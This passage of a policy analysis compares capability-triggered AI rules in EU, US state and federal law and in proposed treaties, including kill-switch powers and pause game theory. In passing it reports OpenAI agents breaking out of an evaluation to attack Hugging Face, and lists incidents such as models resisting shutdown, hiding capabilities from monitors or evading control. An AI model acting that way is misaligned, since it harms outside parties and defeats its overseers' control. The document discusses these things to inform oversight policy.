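The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, fills much of this gap. It is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter covers four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. For each, a developer must define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that its model has not reached. It must also estimate when its models will pass the highest tier they have reached so far. If a risk is unacceptable, or soon will be,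 the developer must reduce it before going further, and may have to withhold or withdraw the model.

This is close to a full capability-triggered rule, with a buffer and an estimate of the time remaining. The developer still chooses the tiers and decides how much risk is acceptable, but it has to justify those choices to the Commission. Even if no catastrophe is imminent, the Act lets the Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

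### State laws in the United States

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have gone further than the state's present law. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Before training a model, developers would have needed a way to shut it down, and they could not have released one that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. Newsom objected that the bill singled out large and expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

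A year later, he signed SB 53, which also relies on size but mainly requires disclosure. Its heavier duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and earn over $500 million a year. These developers must publish and follow a framework that includes the thresholds they use to judge whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The state can fine these developers up to $1 million per violation.

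SB 53 therefore lets the state enforce a developer's voluntary promise for as long as the promise is in the developer's framework. A developer may change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and nothing in SB 53 required the company to keep it. The law also doesn't let the state halt a model.

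New York's RAISE Act uses similar size tests. The legislature first passed a version that would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated amendments that brought the act much closer to California's law. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists a closely related Illinois statute, SB 315. The summary covers a federal bill that would override parts of all three state laws.

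| Law | What switches the duties on | Main duties | Who declares that a model has crossed a capability threshold | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report incidents | The developer, though the Commission can run its own evaluation | Duties apply since August 2025 |
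| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations, plus $500 million in revenue for the heavier duties | Publish and follow a framework; report incidents within 15 days | The developer | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Similar size tests | Similar duties, with 72 hours to report incidents | The developer | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

### The federal bills

Congress had not passed any of the main federal proposals by early December 2026.

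| Proposal | What switches ordinary duties on | When the government could stop a model | Who decides | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | More than 10^26 operations, with more duties for higher revenue and spending | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | Secretary of Commerce | In a House committee; one sponsor is reworking it |
| Anthropic's draft, the AEGIS Act | Very large training runs, plus high AI revenue or research spending | Foreseeable and imminent risk of large-scale harm | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Private draft |
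| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Over $100 million of compute and at least $500 million in revenue | After a covered incident | Secretary of Homeland Security | In a House committee |
| American AI Security Act | Commerce Department regulations for covered models | Before release, during a review of capabilities | National Security Agency (NSA) | In two House committees |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill (2025) | More than 10^26 operations | Before release, if the developer does not take part in testing | Department of Energy | Not enacted |

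The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the most detailed of these. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. The bill's definitions depend on compute and money, although Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, writes that it would set obligations according to what a system can do.

| Developer | Test, with money counted over the past three years | Main duties added |
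|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report before releasing a model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Also has over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Publish and follow a framework; hire an auditor each year; report on risks from internal use |
| Very large | Also has over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Let a licensed evaluator assess its safeguards continuously |

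Suppose a start-up spends $12 billion on AI in three years but earns only $40 million. It would not count as a large developer, so it would need neither a framework nor an auditor. If it used its models only internally, it wouldn't have to publish reports on them either, but it would still have to report serious incidents. Anthropic's draft would probably treat this company as a large developer, because high revenue or high research spending is enough in the policy framework behind the draft.

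The FRONTIER Act would also let officials raise the size thresholds but never lower them. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less compute, only Congress could extend the law to cover them.

The bill addresses capability through the framework, as in California. A large developer would have to set thresholds for judging whether a model has a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk, and use the results to decide whether to release the model or use it internally. However, the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of the bill's passage, and could use them to stop a developer from setting unreasonably high thresholds. The licensed evaluators would judge whether a very large developer's safeguards are adequate, not just whether it follows its own rules.

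The bill defines adequate safeguards as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard could permit a lot of risk. If a model had a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, the expected loss would be $10 billion, and $11 billion in expected benefits would meet the standard. An evaluator would also have to estimate the benefits, which the developer has an incentive to exaggerate.

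The Hawley-Blumenthal bill, as Biometric Update describes it in *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, relies even more heavily on size. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to submit them to the Department of Energy for testing, including by experts who try to break the models' protections. The U.S. Senate text sets a fine of at least $1 million for each day of violation. Developers could not release a model without taking part, but the bill doesn't set a required result, so a model that did very badly could still go on sale. The department would use the results to propose a permanent system of oversight within 360 days. The testing programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

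The American AI Security Act is closer to a capability-triggered rule. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November. According to MeriTalk, developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before first releasing it, and again before deploying a substantially modified version. The agency would look for capabilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. In general, the developer could release the model only after following the agency's recommendations. The government could therefore delay a model's release because of its capabilities, without waiting for an emergency.

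The review would last 30 days, and the agency could extend it by another 30. That is long enough for question sets and many simulated tasks, but much too short for a laboratory trial like the one by Hong and colleagues, which ran for eight weeks before anyone could analyse the results. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model even though testing was late or inconclusive, which is the wrong default for catastrophic harms. The review also comes too late to prevent theft or accidents while the developer is still using the model internally.

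Another bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, does define its main prohibition by capability. It would ban AI that surpasses people in most cognitive fields or could destroy or disempower humanity, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Developers could hardly test safely for the ability to destroy humanity, so the bill also uses training compute as a stand-in. It would pause work on systems trained with at least 10^25 operations until a new federal department had enough staff and had written safety rules.

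### The bills' prospects

This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then will lapse. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November. On 19 November, Trahan instead published an outline of a new version, but the bill text was still unpublished a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

The original bill would stop states from placing new obligations on developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's version would override only weaker state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan's version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. That would bring one dangerous capability into the law directly, rather than through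 the developer's framework. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes by the start of December.

Democrats will control both chambers from January, with 56 of the 100 Senate seats. President Trump has dismissed calls to slow AI down. Overriding a veto would take 67 votes in the Senate, including at least 11 from Republicans. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports bipartisan interest in several areas but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain.

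### When the government could halt a model

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. This power covers every frontier developer, including those too small to need an evaluator. An evaluator that finds such a risk must report it within 72 hours.

The Secretary could then issue a provisional order, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. The order would apply as soon as the developer received it. The developer would have 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days to decide. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days at the latest, so if both sides used all their time, the Secretary would have only five days left to issue a final order. A final order would last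 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after a new finding based on current facts.

The bill defines its trigger, an imminent catastrophic risk, as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is any foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to harm on the same scale as in California's law. Read literally, this is looser than the trigger's name suggests, because a risk can be present even when no catastrophe is near. If a model could coach a novice through making a weapon and its developer had no adequate safeguards, the Secretary could argue that the risk was present on the day a test revealed the capability.

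A judge might reject that argument because it would give the word "imminent" very little effect. If the argument succeeded, though, the Secretary could turn the emergency power into something close to a capability-triggered rule. Under the bill, the Secretary is expected to apply any methods the department has published for assessing such risks. The Secretary could therefore publish a capability test in advance and explain which results would normally lead to an order. An order can also depend on whether the developer has particular safeguards, so it could permit internal use only on secure computers.

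The definition of catastrophic risk covers the storage of a model, but the emergency power covers only development, release and internal use. The Secretary might therefore be unable to intervene if a developer kept a dangerous model on poorly protected computers without using it. Karnofsky's example of a triggered rule bans this kind of storage.

### Anthropic's draft and its critics

In October 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing lawmakers its own AI safety bill. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control.

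Independent evaluators would have to report such a risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing an assessment. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. No other part of the government could suspend a model's development, release or internal use.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" and thought Anthropic had done more than other leading developers. But he considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Several differences support that view:

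| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a model | The Secretary, with court review after a final order | A judge, after a request from the Commerce Department |
| Weapons covered | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber | Biological weapons and cyberattacks |
| Other dangers covered | Evading control; cyberattacks, murder, assault, extortion or theft by a model acting without meaningful oversight | Evading control |

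The FRONTIER Act's list would cover a model that could help someone make a nerve agent, but Anthropic's list apparently would not unless the model also evaded control or took part in a cyberattack.

The main argument for a narrow power is that officials with a broad one could stop a model to punish a company they disliked or to help a competitor. Involving a judge would make that harder. Anthropic has particular reason to worry, since the Trump administration barred it from Pentagon work in February. A spokesperson told Reuters that the draft would let the government "block or deter dangerous deployments of the most powerful models". The draft would also require testing, public reports and outside evaluation before any emergency, so the suspension power would not be the only safeguard.

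But this law would bind Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in making suspension difficult. The high bar also works much better for some dangers than for others. Suppose a test in January shows that a model can coach a novice through making a biological weapon, and an attacker needs six months to finish one. The danger is foreseeable in January, and a capability threshold would require safeguards then. But a judge might not consider the danger imminent until there is evidence of an attacker. By then, the attacker may already have the advice, or thieves may have copied the weights.

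Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that no incident disclosed by the leading developers has caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. The power might still have applied, because the draft requires only a risk of such harm. But the lack of such incidents suggests that a judge would have few precedents for deciding how likely the harm must be.

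Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws. In June, the company wrote that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate". An important question in the dispute is whether the draft is strong enough to justify replacing those laws. A federal law with a late trigger could leave people less protected if it replaced stricter state rules.

### Incidents that the definitions miss

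The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) has a later trigger than either of these proposals. Developers would always have to be able to shut down their systems, but the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown only after determining that a covered incident "has occurred". Covered incidents include resisting a shutdown, hiding a capability from monitors, loss of control, and unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage.

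This bill sets a lower bar for harm than the FRONTIER Act, and some of the incidents it covers require no harm. That makes it useful against a model that has already begun to misbehave. But if testers have found that a model can help make a weapon and nobody has used it for that yet, the bill gives the government no emergency power over it. When there is "evidence of a credible risk", the Secretary would have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a system down, but would not have to impose them.

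Its sponsors, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, introduced it on 23 July and cited the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The bill might not cover that attack, because its definition of an incident excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing" and the agents were taking part in an evaluation. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* concludes that an identical event would not appear to trigger the emergency power.

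The timing helps explain the gap, since the posted draft is dated 13 July, before Hugging Face had disclosed the breach (Virtualization Review, *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced*, 2026). The exclusion also has a sensible purpose. Testers deliberately provoke models into resisting shutdown or hiding their abilities, and developers would run fewer of these tests if provoking that behavior could lead to a government order.

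The government could argue that the exclusion does not cover the attack. The bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and the agents were no longer in one when they broke into another company's systems. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could argue that the evaluation was still under way. A clearer exclusion would cover only what happens inside the test environment, and would end as soon as a model affected anyone outside it.

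The size tests create two more gaps. The bill covers companies that offer their systems to third parties, so a developer that kept its best model for its own research might not have to maintain a way of shutting it down. One of the models in the attack was unreleased. The company must also have earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If "such technology" means a particular model, a new model would be exempt until the following January at the earliest, however capable it was. The Secretary would have to update these definitions every year and could close both gaps, but the first incident might happen before that.

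### The suspension of June 2026

Without any of these laws, the US government has already forced a developer to suspend access to its models. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day, ending a 19-day suspension.

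Export law let the government act quickly, which is useful in an emergency. But no published rule specified which capability would lead to controls or which safeguards would end them. The controls restricted users by nationality, although an American could misuse a dangerous model just as easily. They cut off all customers only because Anthropic could not separate users by nationality. If the department had announced its conditions beforehand, Anthropic could have built a system for verifying users or strengthened the relevant safeguards before releasing the models.

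The Kill Switch Act's sponsors cited both the June suspension and the attack on Hugging Face. Lieu said the government needed "the clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models", according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026). His bill would let a developer ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and would require an answer within five days, but the order would stay in force in the meantime.

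The FRONTIER Act would make its own procedure the only way for federal officials, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any order that bypassed it. But this requirement would apply only if catastrophic risk were a substantial part of the reason for the order, so an official who cited foreign access to sensitive technology instead might still be able to use export controls. Congress would probably have to address export law directly to prevent another halt like the one in June.

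### Laws that wait for a finding

Congress could write a capability-triggered rule now and let an official declare later that a model has met the condition. US courts have accepted laws that depend on an official's finding for more than a century, although the Constitution gives Congress the power to make federal law.

The leading early case is *Field v. Clark* (1892). Congress had exempted sugar, coffee and several other goods from import duties, but it required the President to suspend the exemption for any country whose duties on American products he found unequal and unreasonable. Importers argued that Congress had given away its power to make law. The Supreme Court disagreed, because Congress had already set the duties that would apply after a suspension and the President only had to determine whether the condition for them existed.

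*J.W. Hampton, Jr. & Co. v. United States* (1928) allowed officials more discretion. Congress had let the President change import duties by up to half to equalise production costs at home and abroad. He had to decide whether the condition for a change had been met and how large the change should be. After an investigation, he raised the duty on barium dioxide from 4 to 6 cents a pound. The Court upheld the law because Congress had given him an "intelligible principle" to follow.

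In an AI law based on *Field*, Congress would specify both the capability and the safeguards, and an official would declare only that a model had the capability. In one based on *Hampton*, Congress could set a goal, such as preventing a novice from getting effective help with a weapon, and let an agency adjust the safeguards to achieve it. The *Hampton* approach is more practical if nobody knows which safeguards will work.

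In *Panama Refining Co. v. Ryan* (1935), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the President ban certain shipments of oil, because Congress had given him no standard for deciding when to do so. A law that let an official restrict any AI model whenever it seemed wise might have the same problem. But the Court has not struck down a federal law for giving an agency too much discretion since 1935, and it reaffirmed the "intelligible principle" test in 2025. Even Justice Neil Gorsuch, who wants stricter limits on delegation, accepted in a 2019 dissent that Congress may make a rule's application depend on facts that officials find.

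Congress should be more careful about giving the final decision to a private body. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court rejected a law that let most of the coal industry set wages and hours for the rest. A law that let an auditor halt a competitor's model on its own authority might face a similar challenge. The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem because its private evaluators only refer a danger to the Secretary, who makes the decision.

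### Laws that take effect when a benchmark is met

*How to legislate for AI in an age of uncertainty*, a Financial Times opinion article by a Penn State law professor, proposes using this method for many effects of AI. Legislatures would pass "adaptive" laws now, which would take effect automatically when a benchmark was met. For example, mounting job losses could trigger extra unemployment benefits and higher taxes on the rich. If AI proved harmful to children, other provisions could restrict their access to it. Courts would settle disputes over whether a benchmark had been met.

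The article points out that developers' own if-then commitments are not binding and cover only safety. It also cites state trigger laws on abortion, Medicaid and rent control. Several states passed abortion bans that would take effect if the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, and some took effect within hours of the 2022 ruling that overturned it. Others passed laws to end their expansion of Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, if the federal government reduced its share of the cost.

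These laws could work almost automatically because a court ruling and a funding rate are public and easy to check. Official employment figures are also fairly reliable, but a rule based on them would respond only after people had lost their jobs, just as bank capital falls only after loans go bad. No government statistic shows whether a model can guide a novice through making a weapon. A statute with that trigger would have to specify who runs the tests, how hard the testers must try and what happens if the result is inconclusive, because courts would be too slow to settle these questions afterwards.

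The article presents legislators' freedom to amend an adaptive law as an advantage, but they could also use it to weaken a rule just as a model approached its trigger. Repeal would normally require a public debate, approval by both chambers and the President's signature. Under SB 53 or the original FRONTIER Act, by contrast, a developer could raise the thresholds in its framework and publish its reasons up to 30 days later.

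## Capability triggers in treaty proposals

A national law stops only the developers its government can reach, and developers elsewhere can catch up in the meantime. Anthropic gave much the same reason for dropping its promise to pause alone. A treaty could bind the leading countries, but most proposed treaties limit training compute rather than what a model can do. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, under which governments would pause a model's development if testers found its risk unacceptable.

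### How the Conditional AI Safety Treaty would work

The treaty could work only if both the United States and China joined. Ideally it would cover both military and civilian models, whether a company or a state built them.

Scholefield and colleagues propose that AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, set a compute threshold and revise it over time, but they do not suggest a figure. The institutes or other public bodies would test any model above the threshold at intervals during its development, with at least partial access to its inner workings. Accredited private auditors could check the developer's security and risk management. The institutes could also require a safety case.

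The institutes should be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk from misuse, malfunction or loss of control. If they determine that it does, the government must make sure the developer pauses. These two standards differ when testers cannot rule out a dangerous capability, because an institute is then not convinced that the risk is acceptable but has not determined that it is unacceptable. Leading models are now often in this position, so the treaty would have to specify which standard applies.

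"Unacceptable" also needs a definition. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that safety cases could show that a risk is below a quantified level, and cite a US goal for nuclear reactors of keeping the yearly chance of core damage below 1 in 10,000. Nobody can yet estimate the risk from an AI model nearly as well as the risk from a reactor.

Each country's institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on that country's models, so governments would have to accept each other's results. American officials would then judge American models and Chinese officials Chinese ones, and either government could delay a declaration to protect its own companies' lead. In early 2025, China had no official institute, although researchers had identified five organisations that did similar work between them.

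The pause would apply to the model that failed, and other developers could continue until an institute found the same problem in their own models. The treaty doesn't specify how a pause ends. Presumably the institute could lift it once the developer had reduced the risk, but a government might hesitate to sign without knowing what evidence would be enough.

To verify compliance, governments would mainly monitor computing power. Cloud companies would identify their customers and report how much compute each one used. Governments would track chip sales through customs and financial records, use satellites to look for data centres, and inspect sites. Scholefield and colleagues consider customs and financial records the most feasible method and devices built into chips the least. These methods could help a rival check that a large training run had stopped, but not whether an institute should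 have stopped it earlier, because that depends on what the model can do.

### Other proposals

Scholefield and colleagues also reviewed proposals made since 2023. The table compares those by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil; Tolga Bilge; Robert Trager and colleagues; the campaign group PauseAI; and Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues.

| Proposal | Where restrictions begin | Further limits |
|---|---|---|
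| Miotti and Wasil, in two papers | 10^21 FLOP | Only a multinational laboratory could develop models above 10^24 FLOP |
| Bilge | 10^23 FLOP, above which only a joint international laboratory could develop models | A ban above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Trager and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | Member states would restrict trade in AI products with states that failed to meet the standards |
| PauseAI | 10^25 FLOP, with model size and expected capabilities also considered | Test results would help decide whether development could continue |
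| Cass-Beggs and colleagues | A "tolerable" level of risk, above which only an international laboratory could develop models | A ban above an "unacceptable" level until adequate safety and control methods exist |

The lowest of these thresholds is one ten-thousandth of the one in the EU's AI Act. Only the last two proposals refer to capability or risk in their thresholds, and PauseAI accepts that expected capabilities are hard to predict and that limits based on them are hard to enforce. Unlike several of the other proposals, the conditional treaty has no exemption for an international laboratory.

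The proposals also differ on who has to prove what. Luca Righetti assumes that policymakers will need proof of danger. He would start from an experiment that would persuade them to act, such as a trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon, and work backwards to practical tests. Miotti and Wasil would require developers to give positive evidence of safety. Ideally, they would have developers show how their systems reach conclusions, but they accept that this is not yet possible. The standard of proof matters even more in a treaty, because the evidence has to persuade a rival government that may not be allowed to see all of it.

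Some researchers think a treaty isn't feasible in the near future and prefer to strengthen voluntary standards and existing institutions. Scholefield and colleagues cite a study that found treaties have worked better when they concerned trade or finance and included ways to enforce them. This is an argument for linking AI limits to trade, as Trager and colleagues propose.

### The Beijing red lines

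In March 2024, scientists from China and Western countries met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Their statement, whose signatories included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, set out five red lines. No AI system should:

- be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
- take actions that unduly increase its power and influence
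- substantially increase people's ability to design weapons of mass destruction
- be able to carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or similar harm
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other lines.

Four of the five lines concern what a system can do, while the line on power concerns how it behaves. The scientists wanted developers to show that their systems would not cross the lines, and they wanted governments to register models above certain compute or capability thresholds.

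The statement does not make anyone responsible for declaring that a line has been crossed, and words such as "substantially" and "serious" are open to interpretation. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, people could have disagreed about whether the losses were serious enough to cross the line on cyberattacks. The scientists also had no power to bind their governments. But they showed that experts from both countries can describe the same dangers in the same words, which would give negotiators a place to start.

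### A ban that does not wait for a trigger

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Since nobody could safely test for that, the draft restricts the steps that might lead to it as soon as the treaty takes effect. A new international agency would enforce these limits:

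| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No oversight |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | The country must report the run in advance, and the agency may monitor or pause it |
| Above 10^24 FLOP, or above 10^23 for further training of an existing model | Banned, unless two-thirds of the agency's executive council authorises an exception |

Within 120 days, countries would also have to move every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s to facilities that the agency monitors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At full speed, they would take about two years to perform 10^24 operations but only about ten weeks to perform 10^23, so someone could break the limit on further training with chips that nobody monitors. The draft describes its numbers as guesses that need more study.

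The draft would also ban or control research that makes AI more capable or more efficient, because such research would weaken any fixed compute limit. As a last resort, it would let countries sabotage or destroy AI hardware, even in countries that had not signed. Many governments would probably find this harder to accept than the compute limits.

Even this treaty, which bans runs above a certain size regardless of test results, contains a capability trigger. If monitoring of a permitted run reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", the agency can pause that run, or every run of the same kind, until it considers them safe.

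The authors give two reasons for not waiting. Nobody knows how much further progress would produce superintelligence, so a trigger might come too late. They also think the situation is "already clearly out-of-hand" and doubt that it will become much clearer in time. They accept that governments may prefer smaller steps that preserve the option of a later shutdown, and MIRI's governance team is working on proposals for such steps.

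The case for a conditional treaty is partly political. Scholefield and colleagues warn that the public and policymakers may respond only to evidence of concrete harm. Governments that would refuse an immediate ban might therefore accept a conditional one.

This is a good argument about what governments might sign, but it doesn't answer the objection that a clear warning may never come. The events of 2026 give both sides some support. OpenAI learned of Astra's cyber capabilities through testing before any catastrophe, but the evidence on biological weapons has remained ambiguous.

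The two designs have many of the same requirements, since neither can work unless countries know where the large clusters of chips are. A conditional treaty that left this until the trigger was met would add the 120 days in MIRI's draft to its response time. Governments could therefore start counting chips before settling the argument about triggers.

### Why the leader may refuse to stop

Countries that sign a conditional treaty promise now to stop later if a capability trigger is met. Before then, they may not know which of them will be ahead, so a shared limit looks fair. Once the trigger is met, the leading country has the most to lose by stopping.

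In an example with invented numbers, two states can either stop at the trigger or continue past it. If both continue, the leader gains an advantage worth 20 units and the follower loses 20. Each also suffers 15 units of expected harm from accidents and misuse, so the leader ends up with +5 and the follower with −35. If both stop, each gets 0.

Suppose each state has an even chance of leading. Before the trigger is met, each expects −15 from a race and 0 from the treaty, so both sign. When the trigger is met, the leader knows that it is ahead. It can now get +5 by continuing and 0 by stopping, so it wants to continue, even though its estimate of the danger hasn't changed.

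More generally, let *a* be the leader's advantage, *h* the expected harm to each state and *q* a state's chance of leading. The state expects a payoff of (2*q* − 1)*a* − *h* from a race, and it will sign if that payoff is negative. With the numbers above, it will sign unless it is more than 87.5 percent sure of leading. But once a state knows that it leads, it will stop only if *h* is greater than *a*.

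The United States already believes it is ahead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants American companies to keep their lead, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, also thinks the United States is ahead, but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. If he is right, both countries might still be uncertain enough to sign, but a wider American lead would make that less likely.

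A treaty can make stopping more attractive in several ways:

| Arrangement | Leader's payoff if it stops | Leader's payoff if it continues | Does it stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A promise with no penalty | 0 | +5 | No |
| A penalty of 8, with a 50% chance that other countries agree to impose it | 0 | +1 | No |
| An automatic penalty of 8, but inspectors detect only half of violations | 0 | +1 | No |
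| An automatic penalty of 8, and inspectors detect every violation | 0 | −3 | Yes |
| No penalty, but both states freeze their models and the leader keeps a lead worth 8 | +8 | +5 | Yes |

The penalty works only if it is likely to apply and large enough to hurt the leading country, which may depend least on others.

Verification also helps a leader that would prefer to stop. Suppose it estimates the expected harm at 25 units, so that continuing would leave it with −5. Stopping would be better, unless the follower secretly continued and overtook it. The former leader would then lose 20 units of advantage and still suffer the harm, for a total of −45. It should therefore stop only if the chance of undetected cheating is below about 11 percent.

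The last row of the table suggests a change to the conditional treaty. If only the leader's model has to pause, the follower can keep training until it catches up. If both states freeze their most capable models, the leader keeps some of its advantage. The follower has to stop before its own models are dangerous and ends up with −8, which is still much better than −35.

The states could also freeze their models in stages. Each might halt its largest training runs, wait for inspectors to confirm that the other had done the same, and only then halt smaller ones. A state whose rival cheated would lose less, because it would have given up only part of its programme. But the remaining work could continue during each round of inspection, so the early stages should cover the most dangerous runs.

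### What the Iran deal's snapback did

In the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The deal included a penalty, known as the snapback, that no single country could veto. The deal was a political agreement rather than a treaty, but a United Nations Security Council resolution put the penalty into effect.

Any country still in the deal could notify the Council that another was seriously failing to keep its commitments. The UN sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Any of the five permanent members could veto that resolution, so Russia or China could not use a veto to block the sanctions, as they normally can.

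France, Germany and the United Kingdom gave notice on 28 August 2025. On 19 September, a resolution to continue sanctions relief got only four of the nine votes it needed. A proposal by Russia and China to delay sanctions for six months failed a week later, and the sanctions returned on 27 September, New York time.

The procedure therefore worked as its designers intended, but it did not make Iran comply. Iran, Russia and China rejected the sanctions as legally void, which made them harder to enforce. In November, Iran ended an inspection agreement it had reached with the International Atomic Energy Agency two months earlier. No country could block the snapback, but one still had to start it, and the Europeans did so late. Iran had begun to exceed the deal's limits in 2019, the year after the United States withdrew, and by the time the Europeans acted, Israel and the United States had already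 bombed Iranian nuclear sites.

An AI treaty could copy this procedure by having the United States and China each lift some trade restrictions, which would return if the other country failed to pause a model that met the trigger. Both have restrictions they could use. The United States limits sales of advanced chips, and China had suspended a ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

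But the threat may be weaker than it looks. AsiaOne reports that Bessent said China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chips it could buy under licence, because it was trying to build its own supply. Measurement would also be harder than it was with Iran. Inspectors could weigh Iran's uranium and measure its enrichment, but two governments could easily disagree about whether a model had reached a threshold. Thirty days is also a long wait when capability doubles every four months, because capability would grow by about 19 percent in that time. A treaty could require the pause to begin as soon as a country gives notice, and use the 30 days to settle any dispute.

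### Where diplomacy stands

None of the US-China agreements on AI announced by early December 2026 contains a capability trigger. The two countries' leaders had met three times that year.

| Meeting | Result on AI | What would set it off |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Talks on guardrails, with nothing signed | Nothing |
| Washington, September | A regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents | A serious incident, which the governments have not publicly defined |
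| Shenzhen, November | Agreement that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI | Nothing, because it always applies |

*The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) covers the May talks. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the two governments held their first AI dialogue in September, even as President Trump publicly rejected guardrails. Both governments then announced that the dialogue would cover risks and benefits. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which are almost identical except that the White House refers to "super intelligence" and China refers to AI.

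On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared testing methods would make a later trigger easier to negotiate. But the Shenzhen meeting produced no major breakthrough. Its main new result was the agreement on military decisions, which Bessent described the next day.

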